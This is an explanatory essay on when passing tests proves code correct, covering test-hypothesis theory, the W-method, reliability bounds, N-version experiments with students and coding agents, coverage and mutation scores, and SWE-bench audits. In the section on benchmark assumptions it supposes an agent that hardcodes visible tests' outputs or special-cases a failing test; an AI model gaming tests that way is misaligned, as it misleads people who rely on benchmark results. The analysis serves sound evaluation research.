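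Regression tests often record a mistake that somebody made and that a tester working from the documentation might never imagine. But neither inheriting tests nor generating them from a program involves listing the obligations, so neither method can show that every obligation has a test. Covering every line of the original program doesn't show this either. In the correct cache, for example, `put a, get a` runs the line that moves a pair to the back, but the move has no visible effect when the cache holds only one key.

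Somebody could build the missing list afterwards by matching each clause of a library's documentation to the tests that check it. This would be slow, since the shortest specification in *Commit0* has more than 10,000 tokens and the longest about 300,000. AI agents aren't yet dependable enough to do it instead, as *TestSuiteBench* (2026) found that coding agents have trouble writing strong test suites from specifications.

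With such a list, a benchmark could also report results by requirement, as Fucci and colleagues did on a small scale. Their bowling task had 13 user stories, which are short descriptions of a feature from the user's point of view, each with its own checks. They scored each story separately and averaged the scores, so a story with many checks counted no more than a story with few. They left out of the average any story on which the code passed no checks, which suits a study of how well people did the parts they attempted. An acceptance test would have to count those stories as failures.

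## When would passing a test suite prove the code correct?

A suite with a test for every clause of the specification still tries only a few of the possible inputs. Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972) that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. It had 2^54 possible inputs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Someone who treats the circuit as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, can therefore check only a negligible fraction of its work. Dijkstra advised examining its internal structure. His remark follows from this argument, although it doesn't mention the condition that the program is treated as a black box.

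Tests can prove a program correct if it has so few inputs that a tester can try them all, according to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark. A function that takes a single byte, for example, needs only 256 tests. The tester still has to assume that the function always gives the same output for the same input, because a function that counts its calls and returns a wrong answer on the thousandth would pass all 256. So a finite suite can prove a program correct only if the tester also assumes something about the program. Since the 1970s, researchers have been working out which assumptions are enough.

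### Reliable and valid criteria

Goodenough and Gerhart made the first serious attempt in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), which proves that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem is about criteria for choosing suites, such as "the suite runs every line of the code". Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates the two central definitions as formulas. In words, for a given program and specification:

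- a criterion is **reliable** if any two suites that satisfy it either both pass or both fail;
- a criterion is **valid** if, whenever the program is wrong on some permitted input, at least one suite that satisfies the criterion fails.

The theorem is that if a criterion is both reliable and valid, and a program passes one suite that satisfies it, then the program is correct on every permitted input. To prove this, suppose the program passes such a suite, T, but is wrong on some input. Because the criterion is valid, the program must fail some suite that satisfies it. Because the criterion is reliable, the program must then fail T as well, which contradicts the assumption that it passed.

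In the wrong cache, get returns the value but doesn't move the key to the back. The criterion "never read a key between puts" is reliable for this program because every suite that meets it passes, but for the same reason it isn't valid. The criterion "include at least one five-call sequence over three keys" is valid because a suite that meets it may include one of the 12 sequences that expose the fault. It isn't reliable, because a suite may also leave out all 12.

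Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, credit Weyuker and Ostrand with the observation that every criterion is either reliable or valid for any given program. If the program passes every suite that the criterion allows, the suites all agree, so the criterion is reliable. If the program fails one of them, that failure makes the criterion valid. The difficulty is in having both properties at once, which means that the program either is correct or fails every suite the criterion allows. To establish this, a tester would need to know a lot about the bugs the tests were supposed to find.

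Reliability and validity also depend on the version of the program. Suppose a criterion allows only one suite, the test that makes three puts and checks whether `a` is gone. If an agent's first draft never discards anything, it fails the test, and the criterion is both reliable and valid for that draft. If the agent then revises its code into the wrong cache, the test passes and the criterion is no longer valid. Anyone relying on the theorem therefore has to establish its conditions again after every edit.

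Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, proposed working with classes of inputs instead. In Bougé's account, if the program handles any one input in such a class correctly, it handles them all correctly. If classes like this cover all the permitted inputs, one test from each proves the program correct. Testers using Ostrand and Balcer's category-partition method make the same assumption informally whenever they pick one input to represent a choice. With the wrong cache, the assumption fails for "put a new key into a full cache" until the tester splits that class by order of use, and another fault might need a different split.

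### Why there is no general recipe

Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, uses "reliable" in a different sense, for a suite that exposes an error whenever the program is incorrect. Every program has a finite reliable suite: the empty suite if the program is correct, or a single input on which it fails if it is not. But nobody knows which case applies, and Howden proved that no algorithm can construct a reliable suite for every program.

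For any program M, we can build a cache that works properly except that on its nth call it also runs M for n steps. If M has stopped by then, every later get returns a wrong value. This cache is correct if and only if M never stops. If a procedure could always produce a reliable finite suite, we could find out whether M ever stops by generating the suite for this cache and running it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program, so no procedure can always produce such a suite.

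Howden's result rules out a method that works for all programs, but not methods that work for some. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) covers the case where two programs both belong to a known finite set. A finite number of test inputs can then show whether they are equivalent, because any two programs in the set that behave differently must differ on some input, and a tester can collect one such input for each pair. The expected number of inputs is at most the logarithm of the set's size, so even a very large set might need few tests, but the tester has to know that the program under test is in the set.

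### Test hypotheses

Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, make this kind of knowledge an explicit part of the test. They write the goal as

H + Success(T) ⇒ Correctness,

where T is a suite and H is a set of hypotheses about the program. If an incorrect program passes T, it must violate H. A test hypothesis is thus an assumption about the program under which passing a finite suite implies correctness, and a suite means little without one.

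Their specifications consist of axioms, mostly equations. For the cache, one axiom might be that get(k) straight after put(k, v) returns v. Replacing k and v with particular values gives one test, and the exhaustive test set contains every test that can be made from the axioms this way. Passing all of them is equivalent to correctness under a minimal hypothesis, which Gaudel set out in *Testing can be formal, too* (1995). The hypothesis is that the operations behave like mathematical functions, unaffected by hidden internal state, and that the operations in the specification can produce every value the program can compute. The cache's list doesn't count as hidden, because the specification describes it, but a private count of the calls so far would be hidden if it affected the results.

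The exhaustive test set is usually infinite, so testers add stronger hypotheses to shrink it. Under a uniformity hypothesis, a property that holds for one value in a class holds for every value in that class. Under a regularity hypothesis, a property that holds for everything up to a certain size holds at every size. Bernot and colleagues illustrate both with a routine that inserts a number into a sorted list. Regularity limits the tests to short lists, and uniformity lets the tester fill them with any numbers.

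The tester has to pick values that satisfy the axiom's condition. One axiom, for example, applies only when the new number is no larger than the first number in the list. If the tester picks 2 for the new number and 0 for the first, the condition is false, and the test cannot fail whatever the program does. Bernot and colleagues therefore apply uniformity separately to the inputs that satisfy each condition.

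For the cache, assume that the only thing the code checks about keys and values is whether two keys are equal. Then all that matters about a test's keys is which calls share one. Five calls can share keys in 52 ways, and each call can be a put or a get, which gives 52 × 32 = 1,664 patterns. If each put stores a new value, one test per pattern can stand in for every sequence of five calls. Suppose also, as a regularity hypothesis, that a cache that is correct on all sequences of up to five calls is correct on longer ones. Under these two hypotheses, passing the 1,664 tests proves the cache correct for all keys and for call sequences of any length.

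Two of those tests expose the wrong cache. If the tester had chosen a limit of four calls, no test would have exposed it. The regularity hypothesis for four calls is false for that program, and the tester could not have learned this from the test results.

Stronger hypotheses give smaller suites. At one extreme is the minimal hypothesis with the exhaustive set, and at the other is the hypothesis that the program is correct, which needs no tests. Bernot and colleagues look for a combination in between whose suite is valid and unbiased. A suite is valid if it accepts only correct programs, assuming the hypotheses hold, and unbiased if it never rejects a correct program. (Goodenough and Gerhart apply "valid" to criteria instead of suites.) Any suite drawn from the exhaustive set is unbiased, since each of its tests follows from the specification. An overspecified test makes a suite biased because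 it does not follow from any axiom.

Gaudel reports trials of the approach. For the module that controls door opening on an automatic subway, 25 axioms led to 254 tests. Of these, 230 concerned the emergency stop, and some covered combinations of conditions that hadn't yet been considered during certification. The same strategy would have produced 25,920 tests for one axiom about overspeed control, mostly by ranking speeds that made no difference to the result, so the researchers chose different hypotheses for that axiom.

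Another trial used a procedure from a nuclear shutdown system and 1,345 mutants of it, which are copies with one small deliberate change each. Five suites of 282 tests, all built on the same hypotheses, detected between 96.5% and 97.8% of the mutants. Each of the roughly 29 to 47 mutants that a suite missed either still met the specification or violated the hypotheses.

### A turnstile with two states

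If the software behaves like a finite-state machine, the hypothesis can take a much more concrete form, a limit on the number of states. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gives a way to build the suite, now called the W-method, and proves that it works. Chow was checking designs on paper against a correct version that nobody had written down, but the theorem applies to any two machines that meet its conditions. Here, the known machine is the specification and the unknown one is the implementation. The assumptions are:

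- In both machines, the next output and the next state depend only on the current state and the input. No counter or other variable outside the states affects them.
- Both accept the same inputs, and the specification gives a response to every input in every state.
- The specification has no two states that behave alike and no state that is impossible to reach.
- Both start in a fixed initial state, to which the tester can return the implementation before each sequence.
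- The tester knows an upper limit on the number of states in the implementation, not counting states that behave alike.

A turnstile, as a small example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, coin and push. When it is locked, a coin unlocks it with a click, and a push leaves it blocked. When it is unlocked, it returns any coin, and a push turns it and locks it again.

The method combines sets of input sequences. The first set, P, reaches every state and tries every input there. For the turnstile it contains five sequences: the empty sequence, coin, push, coin-coin and coin-push. The second set, W, tells the states apart. A single push is enough, because a locked turnstile blocks it and an unlocked one turns. If the implementation has no more states than the specification, the suite consists of every sequence in P followed by every sequence in W:

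| Sequence | Expected responses | What the last push checks |
|---|---|---|
| push | blocked | It starts locked |
| coin, push | click, turns | A coin unlocks it |
| push, push | blocked, blocked | A push on a locked turnstile leaves it locked |
| coin, coin, push | click, coin returned, turns | A second coin leaves it unlocked |
| coin, push, push | click, turns, blocked | It locks again after one person |

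If an implementation passes, the final push gets a different response in each of the first two rows, so the implementation has at least two states. By assumption it has at most two, so the tester has identified both. The last four rows then check the response to each input in each state, and which state follows, so the implementation cannot differ from the specification.

A faulty turnstile might return the second coin but still credit it, so that two people can pass. This turnstile has a third state, and it passes all five tests. To catch it, the tester has to insert extra inputs between P and W. If the implementation may have up to e extra states, the method inserts every possible sequence of 0 to e inputs. With two possible inputs, there are 2^(e+1) − 1 of these sequences, so the suite has at most 5(2^(e+1) − 1) tests. The limit is 15 for e = 1, and one of those tests (coin, coin, push,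 push) exposes the double credit. The limit is 10,235 for e = 10 and more than 10 billion for e = 30.

The two-key cache is also a finite-state machine if it has only three possible keys and one fixed value for each. Its ten states are the ten possible lists of at most two keys, and it has six inputs. P has 61 sequences and W has six. Three of the sequences in W read one key each to show what the cache holds, and the other three put in a new key and then read an old one to show the order. A cache with at most ten states is therefore correct if it passes all 61 × 6 = 366 sequences, none longer than five calls. Allowing for ten extra states raises the total to more than 26 billion sequences.

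One of those 366 sequences, `put a, put b, get a, put c, get a`, exposes the wrong cache. The cache has what Chow calls a transfer error, in which a machine gives the right output but moves to the wrong next state. A suite that tries every input in every state will catch every wrong output, but it can miss transfer errors unless it also checks which state the machine moved to.

Chow tried the method with pencil and paper on three systems, assuming no extra states each time. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 sequences, which revealed eight errors. A process-control module needed only 48, which revealed a subtle error that suites covering every transition, or even every pair of successive transitions, could have missed. However, very few real programs fit the model completely. Chow recommends the method for a program's control structure, which determines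 what the program does next, and leaves the handling of data to other tests.

### When more than one output is right

The W-method also needs the specification to fix a single response to each input, and many specifications leave a choice. In the 1990s the computer scientist Jan Tretmans defined a relation for such cases called ioco, short for input-output conformance. An implementation i conforms to a specification s if, after any behaviour that s allows, i can produce only outputs that s also allows at that point:

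**for every σ in Straces(s), out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ).**

Here σ is a sequence of inputs and outputs, Straces(s) contains all the sequences that the specification allows, and "out" gives the set of outputs that could come next. Silence counts as an output, so a program that hangs when the specification requires a response doesn't conform. In practice, a tester treats a program as silent if it produces no output within a set time limit.

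Suppose a looser specification lets a full cache discard either of its keys. After put a, put b and put c, get a may return a's value or signal an error. The correct cache and the wrong one both conform to this specification, because an implementation doesn't have to show every behaviour the specification allows. But if get a signals an error, get b must return b's value, so a cache that has lost both a and b doesn't conform. The relation also doesn't restrict what an implementation does after an input the specification doesn't cover, although Tretmans assumes that the implementation can accept any input at any time.

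In this theory, a suite is sound if every conforming implementation passes it, which rules out false rejects. It is exhaustive if every non-conforming implementation fails it, which rules out false accepts. Barr and colleagues use "sound" almost the other way round, for an oracle that accepts only correct behaviour. A finite suite can easily be sound, because each test only has to accept everything the specification allows. Tretmans gives a procedure that generates sound tests, and the set of all tests it can generate is exhaustive but usually infinite. A finite subset of those tests is still sound, but it is not exhaustive unless the tester makes an assumption about the implementation.

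A program that chooses between behaviours at random also requires a further hypothesis, because it might behave well during the tests and badly afterwards. Gaudel mentions a "fairness hypothesis" from Marc Phalippou's thesis on testing telecommunication systems. It assumes, roughly, that if a tester repeats a test often enough, the program will exhibit all its possible behaviours.

### What a benchmark would have to assume

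Passing the tests would prove an agent's library correct only if the code treated all inputs in each tested class alike (uniformity) and did nothing after a long series of calls that wouldn't already show up in a series as short as the tests (regularity). The code would also have to start each test from the same state and respond repeatably, with no hidden state affecting the results. The tests themselves would have to cover every class and judge the results correctly.

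Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because there is no sensible way to test a system that could be "any demonic system" (Gaudel 2017). For code written by people, testers often appeal to the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers write programs close to correct ones. A programmer trying to implement the specification normally writes a general rule, which tends to treat similar inputs alike, but an agent trying to pass the tests may not write such a rule.

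In the extreme case, the program is just a lookup table of the visible tests' expected outputs. It can be wrong on every other input, so uniformity fails in any class with an untested input, and adding visible tests only makes the table longer. Held-out tests catch a program like this, but an agent might instead write a good general rule and add a special case for one visible test that the rule gets wrong. Uniformity then fails in only one class, and held-out tests will miss the failure unless they include another input from that class.

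A hidden counter breaks regularity and the limit on states. Bernot and colleagues describe a stack, a store that returns the most recently added item first, with a hidden count of the items added since the last removal. When the count is exactly one, reading the top item returns the size of the stack instead. A tester can make a stack that holds only the number 1 by adding 1, or by adding 1 and 2 and then removing the 2. The two stacks have the same size and the same top item. But if the tester adds a 0 to each and reads the top, the first returns 0 and the second returns 2. Comparing the stacks' contents therefore doesn't show that they will behave alike later.

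An agent can write a harmful counter without intending to deceive. Suppose it writes a cache that stamps each entry with the number of the last call that used it, and discards the entry with the lower stamp. If the stamp has 32 bits, it returns to zero after about 4.3 billion calls, and the cache may then discard the key the program has just used. In Chow's terms, the implementation has billions of extra states. Held-out tests won't catch this bug if they are as short as the visible ones.

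Stating the hypotheses at least shows what else to check. *Formal Methods for Software Testing* recommends using them to guide further proofs and tests, or instrumentation that records what the program does as it runs. Gaudel (2017) adds static checks, which examine the code without running it. Someone reading the two-key cache could confirm in a few minutes that it compares keys only for equality and contains no table of test inputs, and would probably notice the 32-bit stamp too. Reading a library of many thousands of lines this way is a much bigger job, which is one reason for interest in machine-checked proofs.

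## How much confidence does a pass give short of proof?

A tester who can't establish those hypotheses can still estimate how often the code will fail in real use through statistical testing. The tester describes the operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in real use, and then draws test inputs at random with those probabilities.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a profile for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The testers first drew a type of emergency, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and then drew its details, such as the break's size and location.

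### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the failure rate, meaning the chance that the program fails on one input from the profile. If the draws are independent, the program passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so **p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**.

For large n this is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

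After 200 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5%. After 770, the median number of tests per program in ProgramBench, it is 0.39%. In 1,000 calls, a user should expect about 15 failures at a rate of 1.5%, with practically no chance of seeing none, and about four at 0.39%, with a 2% chance of none. The bound is only the highest rate reasonably compatible with the clean run, so the program may be far better than this, or even perfect. A program with a higher failure rate would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time, but that doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this program's rate is below the bound.

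Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, question whether software fails at random as hardware does. A faulty program usually fails every time it gets the same triggering input, so the randomness has to come from the inputs. The failure rate therefore depends on the profile of inputs as well as the code. The wrong cache, which ignores reads, fails every time for a user whose sessions all run put a, put b, get a, put c, get a, but never for a user who doesn't read between puts. On random five-call sequences over three keys, it fails one time in 648. It would therefore pass 200 such tests 73% of the time and 770 tests 30% of the time, and a tester would need 1,940 tests for a 95% chance of catching it.

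### Adding what the tester already believed

The bound doesn't account for what the tester knew beforehand. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives Bayesian formulas that combine random test results with prior assumptions about the failure rate. Testers can also adjust the estimate if their assumptions about the input distribution change.

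Littlewood and Wright work through a simple case in which the tester starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Averaging (1 − p)^m over that density gives the chance that the next m runs will all be clean:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

For a user who makes 1,000 calls, the chance of no failures is 17% after 200 clean tests and 44% after 770. For safety-critical software, Littlewood and Wright prefer such predictions to a bound on the failure rate, because people want to know whether the system will work over some period. The reactor software needed 4,603 clean runs to show with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies. Even after those runs, the formula gives it only an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000 emergencies without a failure.

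With few tests, the starting belief largely determines the answer. Someone who already expects one failure in 1,000 (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 999) will expect one in 1,200 after 200 clean tests. Both starting beliefs also spread probability smoothly over all failure rates, so a rate of exactly zero gets none. The formula will therefore give zero probability that the program is correct, however many tests it passes. A tester who wants a nonzero probability of correctness has to assign one at the start.

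A failed test also counts as evidence. If the first failure comes on the 1,000th run, Littlewood and Wright's version of the 99% requirement calls for another 5,635 runs without a failure after the repair. They don't restart the original test, because even a bad program will eventually pass given enough attempts.

### One test per class, or the same number at random

Random testing ignores the classes of input that a tester can derive from a specification. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) found surprisingly little difference between one test from each class and the same number of random tests. The paper extended a model in which a program fails on nearly every input in a few classes and seldom fails in the rest. In every variation, random testing was at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. In the original model, 32 random tests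 did as well as 25 tests, one from each of 25 classes.

Making the inputs within each class more alike hardly changed this. Classes helped when they directed tests to inputs that were likely to cause failures and that random testing rarely picked. The cache's class for order of use is an example. With it, the seven tests for put catch the wrong cache, whereas seven random five-call sequences would catch it about 1% of the time.

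If another cache passes all seven tests, the tester has ruled out a fault they suspected but has learned little about how often the cache will fail in use. Even if the seven tests were random draws, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 35%. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. They particularly distrust release tests that developers assemble from debugging tests, because a test that exposed a fault may reveal little after that fault is fixed. Many of the regression tests that Commit0 inherits probably began as debugging tests.

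### Failures too rare to measure

Halving the bound takes twice as many tests, which soon becomes impractical for life-critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy in real time would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

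This limit is less of a problem for a small library. Three million random tests without a failure lower the bound to one in a million. A computer could run that many on the cache within minutes, if it had an oracle to check the results.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the majority answer. As a way around the limit, this depends on the versions failing independently. If they do, and each of three versions fails on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli argue that confirming independence at such low failure rates would again take an impossible amount of testing. At higher failure rates, testers can check independence directly.

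### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson ran such a check in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Their experiment is also the closest human precedent for library benchmarks. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the same Pascal program without discussing it with one another. The program reads simulated radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. It evaluates 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and produces 241 true-or-false results.

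The students had 15 worked examples and could write their own tests. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program, so that a shared set wouldn't remove the same fault from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference implementation that had been tested on several million cases.

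Six programs never failed. The other 21 were false accepts, although most of them seldom failed. The average failure rate was 0.07%, and 14 of the 27 programs failed on fewer than 100 of the million inputs. The worst failed on 9,656, or just under 1%, and a program with that failure rate has about a 14% chance of passing 200 random cases. All 27 failure rates were below the 1.5% bound, most of them far below it.

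Some of the surviving faults were basic. One program used the y-coordinate of the wrong point in a function call, which caused only 1,297 failures in a million tests. A fault that fails this rarely has a 77% chance of going undetected in 200 tests.

The programs did not fail independently. On 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs, eight did. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the number expected under independence as 127. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. Others forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to misunderstandings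 of geometry and arithmetic, and don't think the specification was ambiguous.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph denied that the experiment was a fair test of the method. They criticised its "casual programming process" and its small scale, and Joseph called 200 acceptance cases too few. They also said their own experiments, which used stricter development methods, had given different results.

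Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that they kept the acceptance test short to avoid removing the faults they wanted to study, and that the students had already tested their programs. They compare the programs' average failure rate of 0.07% with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly and Avizienis, though they concede that the inputs in that experiment may have been unusually hard. Their best argument is that the critics counted identical faults and never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, a pattern that Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examine in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

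A NASA-led group that included Kelly later tested independence on 20 other programs in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the group reached the same conclusion. Better development methods might still reduce shared failures, but the critics had no data showing this. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they studied, so calculations that assume it may be too optimistic. They did not conclude that N-version programming never works.

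### The same test for AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using five agent systems and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each combination of system and model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust.

| | Knight and Leveson (students) | Ron and colleagues (AI agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 27 | 69 |
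| Accepted after 200 cases | 27 | 48 |
| Accepted programs that never failed on a million inputs | 6 | 27 |
| Accepted programs that failed at least once | 21 | 21 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

Of the agents' programs that passed the acceptance test, 44% later failed, compared with 78% of the students' programs. This isn't a clean comparison between people and AI, because the programmers in 1986 were students, and the specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen it or solutions to it in training. Some of the agents' failures also come from an ambiguity about how to compare angles, so a few of their programs may not be wrong.

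The most common mistake was a real error in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but points that form an obtuse triangle fit inside a smaller one. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several agent systems. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed.

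Mistakes shared by the test writer and the programmer can also weaken an acceptance test. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests are likely to make the same errors as people who write programs. ProgramBench takes its expected results from the original program, so a shared misunderstanding can't make them wrong, but the model that wrote the tests may have overlooked the same case as the model that writes the code.

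### Why a benchmark pass doesn't earn the bound

Passing 770 ProgramBench tests does not show that a program's failure rate is below 0.39%. That bound requires tests drawn independently and at random from real use, which ProgramBench's tests are not. They are designed to cover lines of code rather than to match common use, so a rare option may have fifty tests and an everyday one only three. Commit0's tests reflect what maintainers thought worth checking.

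The tests are also related to one another. Dieste and colleagues found groups of tests that passed or failed together, and such a group provides little more evidence than one test. If 770 tests formed 40 such groups, the bound would be about 7%, even if the groups were a random sample of use. A clean run is even weaker evidence if somebody picked it from many attempts.

The true failure rate could be on either side of the calculated bound. Well-chosen tests can find faults that random ones would probably miss, but a suite may omit something that users do every day. Holding out a random third of the tests doesn't solve this. A clean run on that third supports a bound on the failure rate across the whole pool of tests, but that bound applies to users only if the pool resembles what they do.

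## How often does wrong code pass?

Counting false accepts requires knowing which accepted programs are wrong. Researchers can plant faults in a correct program and see how many a test suite detects, or they can take programs that passed and search for inputs on which they fail. Both methods take a lot of work, so testers often settle for measuring code coverage, which requires no faulty programs.

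### Lines that ran

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is stricter, because the tests must also make every decision in the code go each way. For the two-key cache, one test of six calls achieves 100% on both:

put(a, 1), put(a, 2), put(b, 3), put(c, 4), get(b), get(a)

The calls replace a key, fill the cache, force a discard, and read one key that is present and one that is absent. Suppose the test checks that get(b) returns 3 and get(a) signals an error. The wrong cache, in which get doesn't move the key to the back, still passes. If the tester deleted both checks, coverage would stay at 100%, but almost any code that runs would pass.

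In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) measured how well coverage predicts fault detection. They drew 31,000 random subsets, of three to 3,000 tests each, from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. They compared each subset's coverage with the share of planted faults it detected. Among subsets of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted no better than line coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find the untested parts of a program, but not as a target.

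Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to holding suite size constant. They argue that developers usually add a test to reach something new, so coverage and size grow together, and random suites of a fixed size don't resemble the ones developers write. They contrast the result with a 2014 study of 250 Java projects by Gopinath and others, which found that line coverage correlated strongly with the detection of planted faults. That study used project size as a stand-in for suite size. The dispute is mostly about how much of what larger suites find should be attributed to coverage. Neither side's results would justify treating 100% coverage as proof that a suite is strong.

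When language models write tests, the usefulness of coverage as a measure of those tests depends on whether the code they started from was correct. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, collected about 101,000 tests from 11 models for 318 Java methods, each with a buggy and a fixed version. Coverage helped to show which models wrote better tests when they worked from the fixed version, to catch later mistakes, but it did not reliably show whether tests written from the buggy version would expose the bug. An agent that tests a library it has just written is also working from code that may have bugs, so high coverage from its own tests is weak evidence that the library is correct.

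### Planted faults

Mutation testing measures the checks as well as the inputs. The tester runs the suite on many mutants of the program, each with one small fault. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Here is how the six-call test does on five mutants of the cache:

| Fault in the mutant | Result of the six-call test |
|---|---|
| get leaves the pair where it is (the wrong cache) | Missed |
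| put doesn't remove the old pair for the same key | Missed |
| put discards the pair at the back | Caught, because get(b) signals an error |
| put never discards anything | Caught, because get(a) returns a value |
| get returns an empty value for an absent key | Caught, because get(a) signals no error |

The test has 100% coverage and a mutation score of 60%. Another mutant might discard the front pair when two or more pairs remain, instead of exactly two. No test can catch it, because the cache never holds more than two pairs, so the two versions always behave alike. Testers should leave such equivalent mutants out of the score, but no algorithm can identify them all. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that every mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent. The suite for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, missed 35% of the mutants, and some of those probably revealed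 real gaps in the suite.

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, who set out the method in 1978, gave two reasons why a tester might learn about real faults from such small ones. The competent programmer hypothesis implies that real faults are also small departures from a correct program. The coupling effect is the claim that tests sensitive enough to detect all the simple faults will also detect most complicated ones.

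The coupling effect is a tendency, not a theorem, as the cache shows. Suppose `get` wrongly leaves the pair where it is and `put` wrongly discards from the back. The test `put a, put b, get a, put c, get a` catches either fault alone but misses the two together, because discarding from the back then saves the key that the program just read. The plain test with three puts catches the combination, so a suite with both tests catches these faults whether they occur alone or together.

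The evidence on real faults is mixed. According to a review by Chen and colleagues, a 2014 study by Just and others of 357 real faults in Java programs found that mutation scores correlated moderately to strongly with the detection of real faults, and did so better than line coverage. A 2018 study by Papadakis and others found at best a weak correlation when it held suite size constant. In Chen and colleagues' own data on 231 real faults, suites built to reach a given mutation score detected more faults than suites built to reach the same level of coverage, but they were also much larger.

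### Accepted repairs that were wrong

In 2023, EvalPlus added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and showed that thin test suites could inflate benchmark scores. Later audits examined SWE-bench, which gives an agent an existing Python project and a description of a problem, called an issue. The agent writes a code change, called a patch, and passes if the patch satisfies tests from the developers' own fix. The audits below use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experienced engineers had already screened. Repairing a project is different from writing a library, so the error rates don't transfer directly to Commit0 or ProgramBench.

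In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) checked the accepted patches of three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed for their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then used differential testing, in which a language model looked for a test that either the agent's patch or the developers' fix would pass, but not both. The model found one for 29.6% of the patches. Because the issue may allow both behaviours, they examined 77 of these patches by hand, and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. Overall, they estimate that about 11% of accepted patches were incorrect.

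One of the wrong patches was for sympy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error, but it also allowed points whose coordinates really are imaginary.

*UTBoost* (2025) uses a language model to write more tests and reports 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searches more thoroughly, tracing which lines of code the fix affects and generating tests that reach them. A model then writes mutant patches that pass the existing tests, three models vote on whether each mutant is wrong, and another step writes tests to reject the ones judged wrong.

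Yu and colleagues ran both sets of tests on the same 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. *UTBoost*'s tests rejected 105 of them, about 1%, and SWE-ABS's rejected 2,184, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. An audit may therefore find few false accepts because its tests are too weak to catch more.

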